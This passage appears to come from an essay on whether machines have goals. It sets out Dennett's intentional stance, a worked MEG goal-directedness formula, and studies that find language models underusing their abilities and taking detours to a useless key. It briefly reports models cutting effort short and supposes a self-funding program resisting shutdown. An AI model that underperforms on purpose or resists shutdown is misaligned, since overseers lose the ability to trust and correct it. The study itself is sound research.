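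Some goals also work against survival. A hunger striker's goal is clearly her own, although pursuing it may kill her. Jaeger says that most self-sacrifice in nature benefits relatives or other members of the species, and he treats human suicide as an exception that has to overcome a survival instinct. That may explain how such goals are possible, but survival still isn't the standard for judging whether the strike succeeds. If the government gives in and the striker then dies, she has achieved her goal even though she failed to maintain herself.

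A defender can make the weaker claim that only self-maintaining creatures can have goals, even if some of those goals have nothing to do with maintenance. Every known creature with goals may maintain itself, but a feature shared by all known cases isn't always necessary. For example, all known birds hatch from eggs, but hatching from an egg isn't what enables a bird to fly.

Butlin grounds goals in learning for the sake of later reward rather than in self-maintenance. He sets aside biological definitions of agency, including one that Barandiaran co-wrote in 2009. He uses "norm" for any non-arbitrary standard of better or worse performance, which is a weaker requirement than normativity in Barandiaran and Almendros's sense. DQN had nothing at stake when it lost an Atari game, so it can have a goal in Butlin's sense but not in theirs.

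### Goals as predictions

According to Daniel Dennett's intentional stance, a system has a goal if treating it as having one is a good way to predict its behaviour, regardless of how the system originated or is maintained. Someone playing against a chess program can best predict its moves by assuming that it is trying to win and will usually find good ones. In principle she could work out its next move from the state of its circuits, but this would take far too long.

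One objection is that this makes goals relative to the observer. A being that could calculate the path of every electron would not need to think of the program as trying to win, so the program may seem to have a goal only for observers with limited minds like ours.

Dennett replied in 1991 that goals describe real patterns. Roughly, data contain a real pattern if they can be described more briefly than by listing every detail, whether or not anyone has found the shorter description. A being that predicted every electron in a chess computer but never noticed that the program's moves tend towards checkmate would have missed something true about the program.

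This answers the worry much as Weber answered Searle, because whether "it is trying to win" predicts the program's moves doesn't depend on anyone's interests. But Dennett accepts that two descriptions might fit equally well, with no further fact to settle which is right. Descriptions of the CoinRun agent as seeking the coin and as seeking the end of the level seem to fit equally well during training, but he could still prefer one by considering what the agent would have done if the coin had been elsewhere.

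### A score for goal-directedness

MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, turn Dennett's idea into a formula. They begin with a candidate goal, which they write as a utility function U, a rule that gives each outcome a number. They then ask how much better they can predict a system's decisions by assuming that it pursues U than by guessing at random:

MEG = max over *q* of E[ Σ ( log *q*(*d* | *s*) − log(1/*n*) ) ]

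Here *d* is the system's decision in situation *s*, and *n* is the number of options it had. The prediction *q* assigns a probability to each option, Σ adds up the results for all the decisions, and E is the average over what the system really does. Each permitted *q* assumes some level of success at U and is otherwise as random as possible. ("MEG" stands for maximum entropy goal-directedness, entropy being a measure of randomness.)

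In their example, a mouse starts in the middle of a corridor, with cheese equally likely to be on the left or the right. The mouse goes towards the cheese 80 per cent of the time. Suppose getting the cheese is worth +1 and missing it −1.

1. The permitted predictions give the mouse a probability of e^β / (e^β + e^−β) of going towards the cheese, where β stands for how competently it pursues cheese.
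2. The best prediction has β = ln 2, which makes this probability 2 / (2 + 0.5) = 0.8.
3. The average logarithm of the probability given to the mouse's choice is 0.8 ln 0.8 + 0.2 ln 0.2 = −0.50.
4. For random guessing it is ln 0.5 = −0.69.
5. The mouse's score is −0.50 − (−0.69) = 0.19.

The result can also illustrate what Dennett means by a pattern. Recording 1,000 moves takes 1,000 binary digits, one for each left or right. Someone who knows where the cheese was and assumes that the mouse pursues it with this much success could encode the same moves in about 722 digits on average. The 278 digits saved are the mouse's score in different units, and that number doesn't depend on anyone's interest in the mouse.

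It does depend on which goal the experimenter tests. The formula gives these scores for five mice and two candidate goals:

| What the mouse does | Score for getting the cheese | Score for ending up on the right |
|---|---|---|
| Always goes towards the cheese | 0.69 | 0 |
| Goes towards the cheese 80 per cent of the time | 0.19 | 0 |
| Moves at random | 0 | 0 |
| Always goes right | 0 | 0.69 |
| Always goes away from the cheese | 0.69 | 0 |

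The last mouse gets a high score because the formula treats avoiding an outcome the same as pursuing it. MacDermott and colleagues suggest that anyone who dislikes this could make the score negative when a system does worse than chance.

The mouse that always goes right is a more serious problem. An experimenter who tested only for cheese would find no sign of a goal. MacDermott and colleagues also have a version of their measure that searches for the utility function that best fits the behaviour, but someone still has to choose which variables the search can use. If these include the system's own actions, any system that always does the same thing in the same situation can get the highest possible score, because its goal could be to do exactly what it does. For this reason, they don't think scoring a language model by the text it produces would be very informative.

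The score also depends on the test conditions. If the cheese had always been on the right, the first and fourth mice would have behaved identically and scored 0.69 for both goals. This is a simpler form of the CoinRun problem, and the experimenter can solve it here by putting the cheese on the left.

Success at an easy task is also weaker evidence of a goal, because many ways of acting lead to success. MacDermott and colleagues used a grid where the player had to reach a target without falling off a cliff. As they enlarged the target, a perfect player's score for aiming at it went down.

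### Whether language models use their abilities

A system can score badly on such a test because it lacks the ability to reach the goal. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, therefore compare a model's performance with the best it could do with the abilities it has:

GD = (actual performance − random performance) / (best performance with its abilities − random performance)

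A weak model can score 1 if it makes full use of what little ability it has.

Researchers tested eight models from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic in a virtual world of three, four or five blocks, running each model 30 times on each task. In one task, the model had to build the tallest possible tower from two blocks. The blocks were between 5 and 10 centimetres high, and the model could measure them any number of times, but the readings had a typical error of 10 per cent.

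Repeated measurement helps a lot here. With four blocks, each block differs from the next tallest by 1 centimetre on average, and a single reading of a 9-centimetre block is typically wrong by 0.9 centimetres. Averaging nine readings reduces the error to 0.3 centimetres. To find out how accurately each model could measure, the researchers separately asked it to estimate the height of one block. They then simulated 10,000 choices by a model that made errors of the same size and always picked the two blocks that seemed tallest.

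With four blocks, two chosen at random have an average combined height of 15 centimetres, and the two tallest have 17. If a model can measure well enough to average 16.8 but its towers average only 16.2, its score is (16.2 − 15) / (16.8 − 15), or about 0.67.

Every model took fewer measurements of each block when measuring was only the first step of a larger task. In one run, Gemini 1.5 Pro measured each of five blocks once, wrote that it should probably take more readings, and continued without taking them. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came closest to using their full abilities, and their shortfall may have been due to chance. When the researchers prompted Gemini 2.0 Flash to "really go for it", it did better but still performed below its ability.

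The models ranked in much the same order from task to task, which suggests that the score reflects something fairly stable about each model. But these models date from 2025 or earlier, and the researchers left out models trained to reason at length because those models often invented the environment's replies. The scores are therefore a poor guide to how today's models would do.

The test measures only how fully a model pursues the goal in the prompt, but developers may also have trained the models to give short answers or finish quickly. A model that stops measuring early could be doing the tower task poorly or following its training to be brief. Everitt and colleagues acknowledge this and compare it to an animal that gives up some food to save energy. A low score therefore shows that a model doesn't fully use its abilities for the goal in the prompt, but it doesn't show that the model's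 goals are weak.

### A useless key

Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) studied both a model's behaviour and its internal representations in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*. They asked OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B to find its way to a marked square in 300 grids, with ten attempts at each. It chose the best step less often when the grid was larger or had more walls. Rotating or reflecting a grid made no significant difference, which suggests that the model was responding to the task rather than to an accidental feature of the layout.

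The researchers then added a key. When the model needed the key to open a door on the way to the square, it succeeded in every run. When they removed the door, the model still picked up the now useless key in 17 per cent of runs. Of the steps that were not on a shortest route, 75 per cent went towards the key. In another grid, with two equally short routes, the model picked up a useless key on one of them in 67 per cent of runs. A model indifferent to the key would have done so in about half.

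A detour to the key is a mistake by the standard of reaching the square, but a success by the standard of collecting keys. Arghal and colleagues use the standard of reaching the square because that is the task they gave the model. Their results alone can't show whether the model also has some tendency to pursue keys for their own sake, or has learned that keys in games are usually useful.

They also trained small programs, known as probes, to read the model's internal activity. The probes recovered a rough map showing the model's position and the marked square, as well as several planned steps, and the model's moves broadly fitted this map. (This doesn't conflict with the claim by Barandiaran and Almendros that a language model has no internal state. They mean that it keeps no memory of its own once it has finished, while the probes read what is happening during its work.)

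Such a map can help distinguish a mistake from a different goal. If the model walks away from the square but towards where its map puts the square, it probably has the right goal and a bad map. But the researchers decide what each probe detects, and a probe for the marked square won't reveal a goal that nobody thought to test for.

### Three claims about machine goals

Someone who says that a machine has a goal may be making any of three claims:

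1. Ascribing the goal to the machine predicts its behaviour well.
2. The machine sets the standard by which it succeeds or fails.
3. Failing to reach the goal is bad for the machine.

The first claim is true of a chess program, although its designers decided what counts as winning and there is no reason to think that losing is bad for it. The third claim can be true without the first, since lack of oxygen is bad for an unconscious man even if no goal helps to predict what he does. On some organizational accounts, the second claim might be true of the program that pays for its own computers. Showing that running out of money is bad for the program would take a further premise, as would showing that running out of oxygen is bad for a flame.

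The measures of goal-directedness concern only the first claim, while Jaeger, like Barandiaran and Almendros, mainly denies the second. A high score therefore doesn't refute them, and their argument gives no reason to expect a low score.

The first claim matters most for forecasting what a system will do. Predicting whether the self-funding program will resist a shutdown requires knowing whether the goal of staying in operation predicts its behaviour. That goal might predict its behaviour even if a shutdown wouldn't harm the program. The second claim can matter indirectly, because a system that changes its own standards may stop pursuing the goal that used to predict its behaviour. The third matters for how people ought to treat the system, but something can be bad for a system without affecting what it does.

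Even the first claim supports a forecast only for conditions in which the goal still predicts behaviour well. To find out which goal to use, researchers have to create situations in which the possible goals lead to different behaviour.
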